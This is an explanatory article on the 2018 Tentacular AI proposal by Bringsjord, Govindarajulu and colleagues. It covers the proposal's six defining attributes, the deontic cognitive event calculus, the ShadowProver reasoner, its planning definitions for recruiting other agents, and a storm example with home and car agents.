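# Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, as Proposed by Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu and Selmer Bringsjord

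## What is tentacular AI, and who proposed it?

Tentacular AI, or TAI (rhymes with "pie"), is a design for artificial agents that reason in a formal logic. When an agent cannot achieve a goal alone, it brings in other machines and people across any network it can reach. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and colleagues proposed TAI in a short 2018 workshop paper, *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced*.

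Their example begins with a program that runs a house and has one small job, to move a cup from the kitchen table onto a saucer on the same table. AI textbooks would call the program an artificial agent because it takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, computes something, and acts on the result. This definition is very wide, and Bringsjord and colleagues point out that a program for computing factorials meets it, with basic arithmetic as the environment. If the house has a working robot that can handle things on a table, the agent only has to plan, which means finding a sequence of actions that achieves the goal, and then pass the plan to the robot. Researchers solved planning for tabletops decades ago.

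Then the family beagle mangles the robot. An agent that can deal only with the table is now stuck, but a TAI agent would look for help elsewhere in the house. If someone is sitting at the table, it could politely ask them, through a speaker, a phone or smart glasses, to put the cup on the saucer. If nobody is home, it might take control of a family member's toy blimp, which can fly indoors and pick things up. The speaker, glasses and blimp are all part of the Internet of Things, the everyday devices that connect to networks.

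Govindarajulu and Bringsjord complain that AI has been "living a bit of a lie" because it works in small, fixed environments, such as a tabletop where an agent has to move a cup, while a real home also has children, visitors and dogs. They want an agent that can tell when its usual means have failed and find other means elsewhere.

### The authors and their aim

Four of the six authors worked at the Rensselaer AI and Reasoning (RAIR) Lab of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in Troy, New York: Selmer Bringsjord, Naveen Sundar Govindarajulu (who signed as "Naveen Sundar G"), Atriya Sen and Matthew Peveler. The other two, Biplav Srivastava and Kartik Talamadupula, were at IBM Research. The six do not say who contributed which ideas, so the proposal has to count as joint work.

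Govindarajulu's role in the lab's wider programme is clearer. In *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) credit him with having "led on many fronts" over the previous six years. He co-wrote that account, but his software supports it. He wrote ShadowProver, a program that searches for proofs in the logics the lab uses, and Spectra, a planner built on automated reasoning. He is also first author of several papers that turn ethical ideas into formal models (RAIR Lab, 2022). One, from 2017, automates the doctrine of double effect, an old principle about when an act with both good and bad effects is permissible. Others deal with self-sacrifice and virtue. A TAI agent is meant to draw on all of this work.

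Rensselaer and IBM jointly funded the project through a collaboration called the AIRC Program. Two American military funders, the Office of Naval Research and the Air Force Office of Scientific Research, supported some of the research behind it. The paper was written for a July 2018 workshop in Stockholm, Architectures and Evaluation for Generality, Autonomy and Progress in AI. A second paper, with Sen as first author, applied the idea to smart cities later that year.

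Govindarajulu and Bringsjord aimed to bring "a revolutionary kind of AI" into the world within a decade, which would mean by 2028, with agents far more intelligent and powerful than those of the day. They wrote that they had introduced the idea and some elements of an architecture, and were "under no illusion" that they had done more.

### The six attributes

The paper's introduction defines a TAI agent by six requirements, labelled D1 to D6, all of which an agent "must" have. A later caption requires only "one or more" of them, for an agent that needs to recruit others. The stricter version seems to be the intended one, since the paper describes six attributes that distinguish TAI from everything else.

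D1, problem-solving, rules out agents that merely map each input to a response, like the factorial program. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord take problem-solving to require competence across the field: planning, reasoning, learning, communicating, at least simple creativity, and "cognitive robotics", in which a robot's beliefs and intentions determine all its physical actions. D1 therefore already includes much of what the later five items require.

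D2 requires an agent to solve "at least important instances" of problems that are "at and/or above" the Turing-unsolvable ones, a phrase the paper does not define. A problem, in this sense, is an infinite family of questions, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that for some families no program can answer every question correctly. The usual example is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If you had a checker that always got this right, you could write a second program that reads the text of any program, uses the checker to predict what that program will do when it receives its own text as input, and does the opposite. The second program loops forever if the checker's answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "runs forever". When the second program is given its own text, whatever the checker predicts is wrong, so the perfect checker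 cannot exist.

Some problems are even harder than the halting problem. A machine that could somehow look up the answer to any single halting question still couldn't determine, in general, whether a program stops on every possible input. This is presumably what "above" refers to. Individual instances can be trivial, though. For example, a program whose only instruction is to print "hello" will obviously stop.

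D3 requires an agent to justify its solutions with at least an argument or proof that they work and, where appropriate, that they are also safe or ethical. This justification must then be formally verified, a step Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call certification. They call agents that work this way "rationalist". D3 excludes any system that produces right answers with no checkable reason for them. How much certification improves safety is a separate and harder question.

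Bringsjord and colleagues first describe D4 as "theory of mind", the ability to reason about what others believe and want. The home agent needs some of this to ask a person for help, because it has to model that person's mind. They skip the discussion to save space, but add in a parenthesis that the more accurate requirement is "cognitive consciousness". This covers states such as knowing, believing, intending and perceiving, treated purely as structure and computation, so the requirement is not a claim that TAI agents would have feelings. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu (2019), in *Introducing Λ for Measuring Cognitive Consciousness*, separate it sharply from phenomenal consciousness, the felt quality of experiences such as tasting a Burgundy or carving a ski turn at speed.

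Since this kind of consciousness is a matter of structure, they think they can measure it. Their measure, Λ (lambda), assigns numbers to an agent's beliefs, knowledge, intentions and other attitudes according to how complex the formulas that express them are. One component tracks nesting. Believing that it is raining is simple, while believing that you believe that I believe it is raining is third-order, and they doubt that any non-human animal gets that far. Insects score zero. Edgar Allan Poe's fictional detective Dupin scores very high, because in "The Purloined Letter" he reasons about what a criminal believes about the beliefs of the police. Since fictional people can score high, the property Λ measures is far from what most people mean by consciousness, and "sophistication of represented attitudes" might have been a less confusing name for it.

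D5 requires creativity, at a minimum "m-creativity", another label the paper doesn't define. It cites earlier work instead, including a 2016 article in which Bringsjord and Sen called for artificial agents to be creative by way of the Internet of Things. The blimp is the obvious example, since it was a toy and the agent uses it as a crane.

D6 gives TAI its name, and the authors call it the most important of the six. A TAI agent can perceive and act anywhere on the globe through the internet, the Internet of Things and "edge computing" (processing on or near the devices that gather the data). Its environment is therefore planet-wide and varied, whereas a conventional agent has a narrow environment that its designers fixed in advance. The authors describe the conception as entirely formal and independent of biology on Earth, although the name suggests an octopus.

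The RAIR Lab's web summary, *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence*, extends the reach to outer space. According to the summary, D1 to D5 without D6 still give "a distinctive approach to multi-robot/AI problem solving". D1 to D5 describe a kind of reasoner and involve most of the technical work. D6 describes how much of the world that reasoner can reach, and it adds most of the power and presumably most of the danger.

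### Unsolvable problems and the proofs of 2026

Recent AI tests D2 more directly than the other five. In 2018 Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that when AI solves problems, it "invariably achieves this success on problems that are merely algorithmically solvable and tractable", and gave checkers, chess and Go as examples.

This was too strong even then. Alonzo Church and Turing showed in 1936 that provability in first-order logic (the logic of "and", "not", "for all" and "there exists") is Turing-unsolvable, meaning that no program can correctly tell for every statement whether it has a proof. Yet automated theorem provers have been solving instances of that problem for decades. In 1996 one of them, William McCune's EQP, proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question open since the 1930s. Govindarajulu's ShadowProver uses a logic that includes first-order logic, so it too works on instances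 of an unsolvable problem.

By 2026 the instances were much harder. Take the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with $n$ true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which offers three ways to satisfy it, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether some setting of the variables satisfies every condition at once. Trying all the settings takes about $2^n$ steps. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no method does fundamentally better: for some constant $c > 0$, every algorithm needs time $2^{cn}$. In late October 2026 OpenAI announced that its model had refuted this with a faster algorithm. Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially with the size of the puzzle, it needs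 $2^{f(n)}$ steps, where $f(n)$ is at most a constant multiple of

$$\frac{n \log\log n}{\sqrt{\log n}}.$$

The ratio $f(n)/n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, so it eventually drops below any positive constant $c$. The proof came with a version in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterwards, two researchers posted simpler proofs within days, and there was an elementary proof by the end of November.

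Finding a proof of a given statement is an instance of a Turing-unsolvable problem, and this instance was important. Fortnow's post lists results about the difficulty of other problems that computer scientists had derived from ETH, and all of them have now lost that support. Taken literally, then, D2 is something AI systems can do, at least in mathematics, and the contrast drawn in 2018 no longer holds.

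No computer has got past Turing's limit, though. No program can decide, for every statement, whether it has a proof. If a proof exists, a program that lists every possible proof in order of length and checks each one will eventually find it. If not, the program runs forever without ever establishing that there is none. Blind search could therefore have found every theorem that a machine proves, given an absurd amount of time. OpenAI's model got there in a usable amount of time, which is an enormous practical difference but doesn't change what is computable. 3-SAT was always solvable, but slowly, and in practice it is still slow. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, worked out that the algorithm behind the best bound tries every setting whenever the input has fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, which is more than any computer could store.

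One success is also little evidence of how often such a system succeeds. Earlier that October, OpenAI had released 722 manuscripts that settled 372 open problems, and Fortnow noted in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) that the AI had solved under a tenth of the problems it received. This doesn't count against D2 as written, which requires important instances but no particular success rate.

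The paper does not require a machine to go beyond what any Turing machine can compute, though Bringsjord may have had that in mind. He has long argued that human minds do so, in works such as *Superminds* and "The Modal Argument for Hypercomputing Minds", but this is his view, not a joint position of the six authors. If D2 did require it, nothing from 2026 would come close, and no amount of progress on ordinary chips would help.

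The ETH proof also comes close to meeting D3, since Lean formally verified the argument. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim. Szeider checked this and found the statement correct, though for a slightly weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper.

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu would insist on D4. They hold that systems built purely by machine learning appear to have no cognitive consciousness, because they contain none of the explicit beliefs and intentions that Λ takes as its input. By that standard, a neural network could refute a famous hypothesis and still score the same as an insect. They expected machine-learning researchers to object, and those researchers now have a better case than they did in 2019. Either a machine can do first-rate mathematics without cognitive consciousness, in which case D4 matters less to problem-solving than Bringsjord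 and Govindarajulu supposed, or Λ measures cognitive consciousness from the wrong inputs.

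## In what logic do the agents reason, and how are proofs found?

A TAI agent has to work out what people and other machines believe, want and ought to do, in steps that a computer can check. Bringsjord and colleagues use the deontic cognitive event calculus (DCEC) for this ("deontic" means relating to duty). DCEC is one of a family of logics the RAIR Lab calls cognitive calculi, which combine operators for mental states, such as knowing and intending, with rules for using those operators in proofs.

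### Why ordinary logic goes wrong

In first-order logic you can always swap equals for equals. If $x = 4$, then whatever is true of $x$ is true of 4. Logicians call such a language extensional, meaning that the truth of a statement depends only on what its terms stand for and which of its component statements are true.

Knowledge doesn't work like that, and Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, show why with a small murder case. An agent $a$, say a detective, knows that the killer is the owner of the knife. Moe owns the knife, but the detective hasn't found that out, and so doesn't know that Moe is the killer. There is nothing odd about this situation. But suppose we write "knows" as an ordinary predicate $K$:

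1. $K(a, \text{Killer}(\text{owner}(\text{knife})))$, given.
2. $\neg K(a, \text{Killer}(\text{Moe}))$, given.
3. $\text{Moe} = \text{owner}(\text{knife})$, given.
4. $K(a, \text{Killer}(\text{Moe}))$, by using line 3 to swap the names in line 1.
5. Contradiction, from lines 2 and 4.

Three true premises have led to a contradiction, from which any statement follows in first-order logic. Even without line 2, line 4 would be false. An agent that reasoned this way would credit people with knowledge they lack, and so wouldn't tell them things they need to know.

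Contexts such as "a knows that ..." are intensional (not "intentional"). DCEC therefore makes $\mathbf{K}$ a modal operator, a symbol that turns a statement into one about someone's attitude to it. An identity that holds outside the operator no longer allows one term to be swapped for another inside it. If the detective later learns that Moe owns the knife, the conclusion then follows from two things the detective knows.

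Govindarajulu and Bringsjord point to more elaborate first-order encodings of belief that also break down, but these failures don't show that first-order logic can't handle belief. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) states a theorem that every inference by mechanically checkable rules has a first-order counterpart, because first-order logic can describe the workings of a Turing machine. All the rules of a modal logic can be written in first-order logic, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu accept that this is accurate but complain that it can be "excruciatingly slow". So the case for DCEC is mostly about speed and convenience.

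### The language

Every term in DCEC has a sort, much as variables in many programming languages have types. The main sorts are agents (human or not), times, events, action types (such as eating in general), actions (a kind of event, such as Jack's eating) and fluents (states of the world that can change, such as the cup being on the saucer).

The core of the logic is the event calculus, an older first-order system for reasoning about change. Its symbols express that an event happens at a time, that it initiates or terminates a fluent, and that a fluent holds at a time. Suppose the robot puts the cup on the saucer at noon. This initiates the fluent "cup on saucer". If no event terminates it before one o'clock, it still holds at one, without having to be restated for each minute in between.

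The modal operators sit on top of this core:

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ knows at time $t$ that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{B}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ believes at $t$ that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{D}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ desires at $t$ that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{I}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ intends at $t$ that $\varphi$ |
| $\mathbf{P}(a,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ perceives at $t$ that $\varphi$ |
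| $\mathbf{C}(t,\varphi)$ | at $t$ it is common knowledge that $\varphi$: everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on |
| $\mathbf{S}(a,b,t,\varphi)$ | $a$ tells $b$ at $t$ that $\varphi$ (without $b$, a public announcement) |
| $\mathbf{O}(a,t,\varphi,\chi)$ | if $\varphi$, then $a$ ought at $t$ to see to it that $\chi$ |

Since $\varphi$ can itself contain operators, they nest. One formula in the 2018 paper is

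$$\mathbf{B}(a, \text{now}, \mathbf{B}(b, \text{now}, \forall r : \text{clean}(r))),$$

or, in English, "$a$ believes now that $b$ believes now that every room is clean". Bringsjord and colleagues offer it as an example of a goal, so a TAI agent could set out to change what one person thinks about another person's beliefs.

The obligation operator takes a condition as well as a duty because simpler versions lead to contradictions. Bringsjord and colleagues don't spell these out, but the best known is one that the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published in 1963. Suppose you ought to go and help your neighbours. It ought to be that, if you go, you tell them first. If you don't go, you ought not to tell them. In fact, you don't go. In standard deontic logic, where "ought" applies to a single statement, the first two sentences imply that you ought to tell them and the last two imply that you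 ought not to. That logic doesn't allow both. DCEC can record one duty to tell them on condition that you go, and another not to tell them on condition that you don't. Only the second condition is met, so there is no contradiction.

### The rules

The 2018 paper prints five rules for the operators, in addition to the usual ones for first-order logic. In each, the premises stand above the line and the conclusion below it. The first uses $\Gamma \vdash \varphi$, which means that $\varphi$ has a proof from the set of formulas $\Gamma$:

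$$\frac{\mathbf{K}(a,t_1,\Gamma) \qquad \Gamma \vdash \varphi \qquad t_1 \le t_2}{\mathbf{K}(a,t_2,\varphi)}\;[I_{\mathbf{K}}]$$

If an agent knows everything in $\Gamma$, it also knows whatever follows from $\Gamma$, both now and at every later time. The rule for belief, $I_{\mathbf{B}}$, is the same with $\mathbf{B}$ in place of $\mathbf{K}$. The third rule is that what an agent knows is true:

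$$\frac{\mathbf{K}(a,t,\varphi)}{\varphi}\;[I_4]$$

The other two connect duty to intention and intention to action:

$$\frac{\mathbf{B}(a,t,\varphi) \qquad \mathbf{B}(a,t,\mathbf{O}(a,t,\varphi,\chi)) \qquad \mathbf{O}(a,t,\varphi,\chi)}{\mathbf{K}(a,t,\mathbf{I}(a,t,\chi))}\;[I_{14}]$$

$$\frac{t < t' \qquad \mathbf{I}(a,t,\psi)}{\mathbf{P}(a,t',\psi)}\;[I_{13}]$$

By $I_{14}$, if an agent has a duty, believes that it does, and believes that the condition for the duty holds, then it knows that it intends to do its duty. By $I_{13}$, if an agent intends something to be so, it later perceives that it is so.

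Bringsjord and colleagues admit that these are idealisations. People do not believe everything that follows from their beliefs, though the authors think that organisations, nations and other strategic actors come closer. They also admit that $I_{13}$ ignores agents who fail to carry out their intentions.

That second admission matters because the fuller list of rules that Govindarajulu and Bringsjord printed in 2017 includes the principle that agents know whatever they perceive. Together with the other rules, this implies that agents fulfil every duty they recognise. If an agent recognises a duty, then by $I_{14}$ and $I_4$ it intends to do it, by $I_{13}$ it later perceives that it is done, so it knows that it is done, and by $I_4$ again it is done. Describing someone who knows they ought to help their neighbours but stays at home anyway therefore produces a contradiction. The rules as printed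 can't be used to predict whether an agent will do a duty it recognises, because they already assume that it will. The lab has modelled weakness of will in a dialect of DCEC, which presumably changed one of these rules. Two recognised duties that conflict also produce a contradiction, which is a good reason to keep legal and moral obligations apart, as the 2018 paper proposes.

The 2018 wording of $I_{13}$ applies to any statement $\psi$, so if an agent intends that every room be clean, it follows that every room is clean. The 2017 version is more sensible because it covers only actions.

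Another problem is that beliefs carry forward in time and no rule removes them. This is harmless for a correct belief about a fixed moment, such as "the beagle was asleep at noon". But suppose a home agent believes on Monday that the alarm battery will work on Friday, and on Friday perceives that the battery is dead. It now believes both that the battery works and that it doesn't, so by $I_{\mathbf{B}}$ it believes every statement in the language. This is a serious problem for an agent meant to cope with unexpected events, such as a dog mangling the robot.

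*Argument-based inductive logics, with coverage of compromised perception* (Bringsjord, Giancola and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem with a second calculus, in which beliefs have strengths, with five positive levels. Perceiving something yields a belief at level 4, one short of certainty, and hearing something from another agent yields a belief at level 1. A graded belief carries forward only if there is no proof that the agent has stopped holding it. A conclusion is only as strong as the weakest belief behind it, and an agent can't draw graded conclusions from a set of beliefs that contradict one another. These rules fit the home with the beagle much better. But they are added to DCEC's rules without replacing any, so an agent can still go straight from perceiving something to knowing it. The 2018 paper also defines TAI in a different logic from this one.

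### Meaning without possible worlds

DCEC's modal operators get their meaning from the rules of proof alone, an approach called proof-theoretic semantics. Most logicians instead explain knowledge using possible worlds: you know that it is raining if it is raining in every world compatible with your information. RAIR Lab's *Cognitive Calculi* explains how to build a logic like DCEC. You take a logical system (a language, rules of inference and a semantics), add operators for mental verbs, delete the semantics, and add rules for the new operators.

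The best argument for doing this concerns justification. In slides for a 2019 talk, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2019), in *Toward proof-theoretic semantics for the deontic cognitive event calculus*, point out that knowing something requires an argument for it, which is hard to model with possible worlds. A proof is an argument already. They also object that possible worlds are "not cognitively realistic". This is less convincing, because the most notorious unrealistic feature of the possible-worlds account is that agents know everything that follows from what they know, and $I_{\mathbf{K}}$ builds the same feature into DCEC. (It is easier to weaken a rule than to redesign a semantics, though.)

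A big practical advantage of possible worlds is that you can use them to show that something has no proof. If you can describe a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false, called a countermodel, you can stop searching. *Mechanising Gödel-Löb provability logic in HOL Light* (2022) describes a prover of this kind for another modal logic. A computer-checked proof shows that its rules are complete, meaning they can derive every valid formula. When a search for a proof fails, the prover can return a countermodel. This would be useful to a TAI agent, which has to establish that it can't reach a goal alone before it calls on others.

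The 2019 slides begin something similar for DCEC, covering a small fragment with belief as its only modal operator and no quantifiers. Each agent's beliefs have their own structure, which consists of a set of plain formulas and a further structure for each agent. "Ann believes that Bob believes it is raining" is true if "it is raining" follows from the formulas in the structure for Bob, inside the structure for Ann. This looks much like a model theory, with sets of formulas in place of worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord proved that two rules of inference preserve truth in these structures, and left theorems about more operators for future work.

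### How ShadowProver searches

Researchers have spent decades making first-order provers fast, and Govindarajulu's ShadowProver uses one of them, SNARK. There are two obvious ways to use a first-order prover on modal formulas. One is to treat the operators as ordinary predicates, which is fast but leads to the trouble with Moe. The other is to encode all the modal rules, which is accurate but slow.

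ShadowProver avoids both by a trick called shadowing. Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler (2019), in *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics*, set it out for a cut-down calculus with only belief, obligation and goals:

1. Replace every modal formula with a plain atom, a symbol with no internal structure. The same formula always gets the same atom.
2. Ask the first-order prover for a proof of the goal. If it finds one, stop.
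3. Otherwise, go back to the original formulas, apply whatever modal rules fit, and add the results to the premises.
4. If this has added anything new, return to step 1. If not, report failure.

Suppose the premise is $\mathbf{K}(a,t,\text{raining})$ and the goal is $\text{raining}$. On the first pass, the program replaces the premise with an atom, $s$. The prover can't derive $\text{raining}$ from $s$ because the two symbols are unrelated. The program then applies $I_4$, the rule that whatever an agent knows is true, and adds $\text{raining}$ to the premises. On the second pass, the goal is one of the premises, so the proof succeeds.

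Shadowing also solves the problem with Moe. It replaces "The detective knows that the owner of the knife is the killer" with one atom and "the detective knows that Moe is the killer" with another. Neither atom contains a name, so the equation between Moe and the owner of the knife can't be used to substitute one for the other.

The method can handle nested beliefs. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, which calls the same loop ShadowReasoner, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu describe Robert, a dinner guest at a grand mansion. It is common knowledge that Robert sees the host displaying wealth, and that people who display wealth are wealthy. The program proved that Robert believes the host is wealthy, that the host believes that Robert believes this, and that Robert believes that the host believes that Robert believes it. This took about 0.9 seconds. These problems are small, however, and a TAI agent reasoning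 about a city's worth of devices would have far more premises.

The published sketch is not enough for some premises, such as "for every room $r$, $a$ knows that $r$ is clean". Shadowing replaces "$a$ knows that $r$ is clean" with an atom that contains no variable, so the first-order prover can't derive "$a$ knows that the kitchen is clean" from the premise. TAI needs this kind of step constantly, since the duties in its storm example hold "for all $t$". The working program presumably has an extra rule for it.

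Another difficulty with step 2 is that the sketch assumes the first-order prover reports failure when there is no proof, but it may run forever instead. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they handle this by stopping the search after a preset time, though none of their three case studies came near the limit. A report of failure may therefore mean that no proof exists, or only that the program ran out of time.

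Govindarajulu and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet proved the algorithm sound (it finds only correct proofs) or complete (it finds a proof whenever one exists). They had not compared it with other provers because no similar system for DCEC existed, but they planned to isolate fragments of the logic that would allow a comparison. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu considered the objection that QMLTP, a standard library of test problems for quantified modal logic, was already available. They replied that their operators refer to particular agents and times, and that their goals were different. This explains why the library can't test all of DCEC, but not why it couldn't test a fragment with one agent and one moment.

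The lab appears to have published neither the proofs nor the benchmarks since. In 2024 Bringsjord and colleagues called soundness and completeness "beyond scope" and directed readers to work from 2019. The lack of a soundness proof is less worrying, because ShadowProver returns a proof and a separate program can check each step, much as Lean does for proofs in mathematics. Incompleteness is harder to work around, since there is nothing to check when a search finds no proof.

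Other researchers have obtained stronger guarantees for logics of duty and action. *Proof Theory and Decision Procedures for Deontic STIT Logics* (2024) gives proof-search procedures for logics built around the idea that an agent "sees to it that" something happens. These procedures are designed to terminate correctly and to return a certificate whether the formula is valid or invalid. Such guarantees generally require a more restricted language. Bringsjord and colleagues say they don't want to give up expressive power for easier computation, because they think human reasoning needs all of it.

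According to the setup notes in RAIR Lab's *ShadowProver* repository, the prover requires Java 8, released in 2014, and is known not to work on newer versions.

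## How does an agent work out that it needs others, and recruit them?

Bringsjord and colleagues define TAI in terms of planning. An agent works out what it has to achieve, proves that it can't achieve it alone, and then makes a plan that involves others. The definitions are short, and several need correcting.

### From contract to goal

The starting point is $\Gamma(t)$, a set of formulas that describes the state of affairs at time $t$. It includes ordinary facts, such as the robot being broken, and every agent's obligations and prohibitions. The formulas that describe agent $a$'s duties make up its contract, $\mathbf{c}(a,t) \subseteq \Gamma(t)$.

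A goal is something the agent believes it needs in order to keep its contract. Formally, $g$ is a goal for $a$ at time $t$ if

$$\mathbf{B}(a,t,\neg g \to \neg C).$$

Here $C$ is the conjunction of all the formulas in the later contract, $\mathbf{c}(a,t+\delta)$, and $\delta$ is some length of time. The intended meaning is "$a$ believes that if $g$ doesn't hold, its contract will be violated at $t+\delta$". For example, if a home agent has to keep the house stocked with water and batteries, having water is a goal, because the agent breaks its contract without it. Achieving one goal may not be enough, since the house also needs batteries.

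The formula doesn't quite express this. A contract consists of obligations, and to deny an obligation is to say that the agent doesn't have it, not that the agent has broken it. If you owe a friend ten dollars and never pay, you still owe it. The formula should contain what the obligations require instead of the obligations themselves.

### Plans

The formula $can(a,\alpha,t)$ means that agent $a$ can perform an action of type $\alpha$ at time $t$. A vacuuming agent can move around the floor, for example, and an agent on a phone can display a notification. One axiom says that agents never do what they can't do:

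$$\neg can(a,\alpha,t) \to \neg happens(action(a,\alpha),t).$$

A consistent plan $\rho$, made at time $t$, is a list of agents $a_1,\dots,a_n$ with actions $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_n$ and times $t_1,\dots,t_n$. All the times are after $t$, and each is later than the one before. Each agent must be able to perform its action at its assigned time, and the statement that it does so must be consistent with $\Gamma(t)$.

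Write $h_i$ for the statement that $a_i$ performs $\alpha_i$ at $t_i$. The plan satisfies a goal $g$ if $g$ follows once you add these statements to what is already the case:

$$\Gamma(t) \cup \{h_1,\dots,h_n\} \vdash g.$$

Bringsjord and colleagues shorten this to $\Gamma \vdash (\rho \to g)$, so showing that a plan works means finding a proof. For example, if $\Gamma(t)$ implies that the cup will be on the saucer once the robot puts it there, then adding "the robot puts it there at noon" gives a proof of the goal.

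Since the times must strictly increase, no plan can have two robots lift a sofa at the same moment, which is an odd restriction in a theory of cooperation. The consistency condition is also too weak, because it tests each action separately. Suppose the robot has enough charge for one more trip. Fetching water and fetching batteries are each consistent with $\Gamma(t)$, but doing both is not. Adding both actions to $\Gamma(t)$ therefore produces a contradiction, from which every statement follows. By the definition as printed, "fetch the water, then fetch the batteries" is then a consistent plan that satisfies every goal. An easy fix is to require that all the actions together be consistent with $\Gamma(t)$.

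Govindarajulu and Bringsjord add a "uniform planning constraint", which requires the planner to represent plans and goals, and reason about them, in its own language. They introduce a sort for plans and a predicate, $plan(\rho,a_1,\dots,a_n)$, which means that $\rho$ is a plan involving the agents $a_1,\dots,a_n$. In most planning systems, a plan is just the program's output and can't be referred to in the language used to describe cups and robots, but a TAI agent has to be able to state that no plan exists.

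### Two steps and two levels

Suppose an agent $\tau$ comes up with a goal $g$ at time $t'$. To count as a Level(1) TAI agent, it must do the following:

1. Prove that no plan involving only itself achieves $g$, and declare this: $\Gamma \vdash \mathbf{S}(\tau,t',\neg\exists\rho:(plan(\rho,\tau) \land \rho \to g))$.
2. Produce a plan for $g$ that involves at least one other agent, and declare it: $\Gamma \vdash \mathbf{S}(\tau,t',(plan(\rho,a_1,\dots,\tau,\dots,a_n) \land \rho \to g))$.

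It must also know what everyone can do. For every agent $a$, action $\alpha$ and time $t$,

$$\Gamma \vdash can(a,\alpha,t) \to \mathbf{K}(\tau,t',can(a,\alpha,t)).$$

A Level(2) agent takes the same two steps, but it only believes that others have these abilities, so $\mathbf{B}$ replaces $\mathbf{K}$. Bringsjord and colleagues introduce this level for agents with imperfect knowledge, which can learn about others by observing them or reading their specifications.

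A Level(2) agent can be wrong about abilities in only one way, by believing that an agent can do something it can't. It may believe that a blimp with a flat battery can fly. But if the neighbour's robot can climb a ladder, the Level(2) agent must believe that it can, because the condition still covers everything that any agent is able to do. No real agent on a planet-wide network would meet this condition. It would be more sensible to require only that the agent believe enough to find a plan.

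Agents at both levels are "first-order" tentacular agents. A higher-order agent deliberately leads other agents to act in a tentacular way. For example, a home agent might report a blocked road to a city agent, expecting the city agent to find that it can't clear the road alone and to call in snowploughs. The home agent would have to reason about the city agent's plans, which is why the authors think the uniform planning constraint matters most here.

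Agents can also differ in the complexity of their goals, from a single fact ("the kitchen is clean") through general statements ("every room is clean") to one person's beliefs about another's beliefs. Some agents may plan in this way for many goals, though one is enough to qualify. Several plans will usually achieve the same goal, some using more resources than others, but the definitions include no rule for choosing among them.

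The definitions require little recruiting. Their last step is for $\tau$ to declare a plan, and no other agent has to hear it, agree to it or carry it out. The definitions also apply to more agents than the authors seem to intend. For example, the home agent that has to move a cup has no arm, so it can't move the cup alone even when the tabletop robot is working. Directing the robot to do it, which the authors call "nothing to write home about", fits the two steps. Whether this is tentacular depends on whether you count the robot as a separate agent or as part of the home agent's equipment.

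### The storm

Bringsjord and colleagues illustrate all this with a commuter, $j$, whose car agent $a_c$ notices unusual traffic heading for the local store. They give nine numbered formulas from $\Gamma$. In the versions below, $stocked$ is short for "the quantity of every supply is above zero", $rec(t)$ for "$a_c$ recommends at $t$ that $j$ go shopping", and $ask(t)$ for "$a_h$ asks $a_c$ at $t$ to recommend it":

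| | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | $\mathbf{B}(a_c,t_0,crowded(store) \to unusual)$ | The car agent believes that a crowded store means something unusual is happening. |
| f2 | $\mathbf{P}(a_c,t_1,crowded(store))$ | It sees that the store is crowded. |
| f3 | $\forall t:\mathbf{O}(a_c,t,unusual,happens(action(a_c,check(weather)),t+1))$ | If something unusual is happening, it ought to check the weather. |
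| f4 | $\forall a: happens(action(a,check(weather)),t_3) \to \mathbf{K}(a,t_4,storm)$ | Any agent that checks the weather then knows that a storm is coming. |
| f5 | $\forall t:\mathbf{O}(a_c,t,storm,\mathbf{S}(a_c,a_h,t+1,storm))$ | If a storm is coming, the car agent ought to tell the home agent, $a_h$. |
| f6 | $\forall t:\mathbf{O}(a_h,t,storm,stocked)$ | If a storm is coming, the home agent ought to see to it that every supply is in stock. |
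| f7 | $\mathbf{K}(a_h,t_5,shops(j,today) \lor shops(j,tomorrow) \to stocked)$ | The home agent knows that if $j$ shops today or tomorrow, every supply will be in stock. |
| f8 | $\forall t:\mathbf{B}(a_h,t,rec(t) \to shops(j))$ | It believes that if the car agent recommends shopping, $j$ will shop. |
| f9 | $\forall t:\mathbf{B}(a_h,t,ask(t) \to rec(t))$ | It believes that if it asks the car agent to recommend shopping, the car agent will do so. |

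By two more formulas, the car agent always believes f3 and f5. Assuming that agents also believe what they perceive, the car agent believes, from f1 and f2, that something unusual is happening. It has a duty to check the weather in that case and recognises the duty, so it checks, by the rules for duty and intention ($I_{14}$ and $I_{13}$). It learns of the storm and, by the same rules, tells the home agent.

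The home agent needs to get the supplies. It learns from a third agent, which manages $j$'s calendar, that shopping tomorrow is impossible, so it asks the car agent to recommend shopping on the way home. The car agent does so, and $j$ stops at the store.

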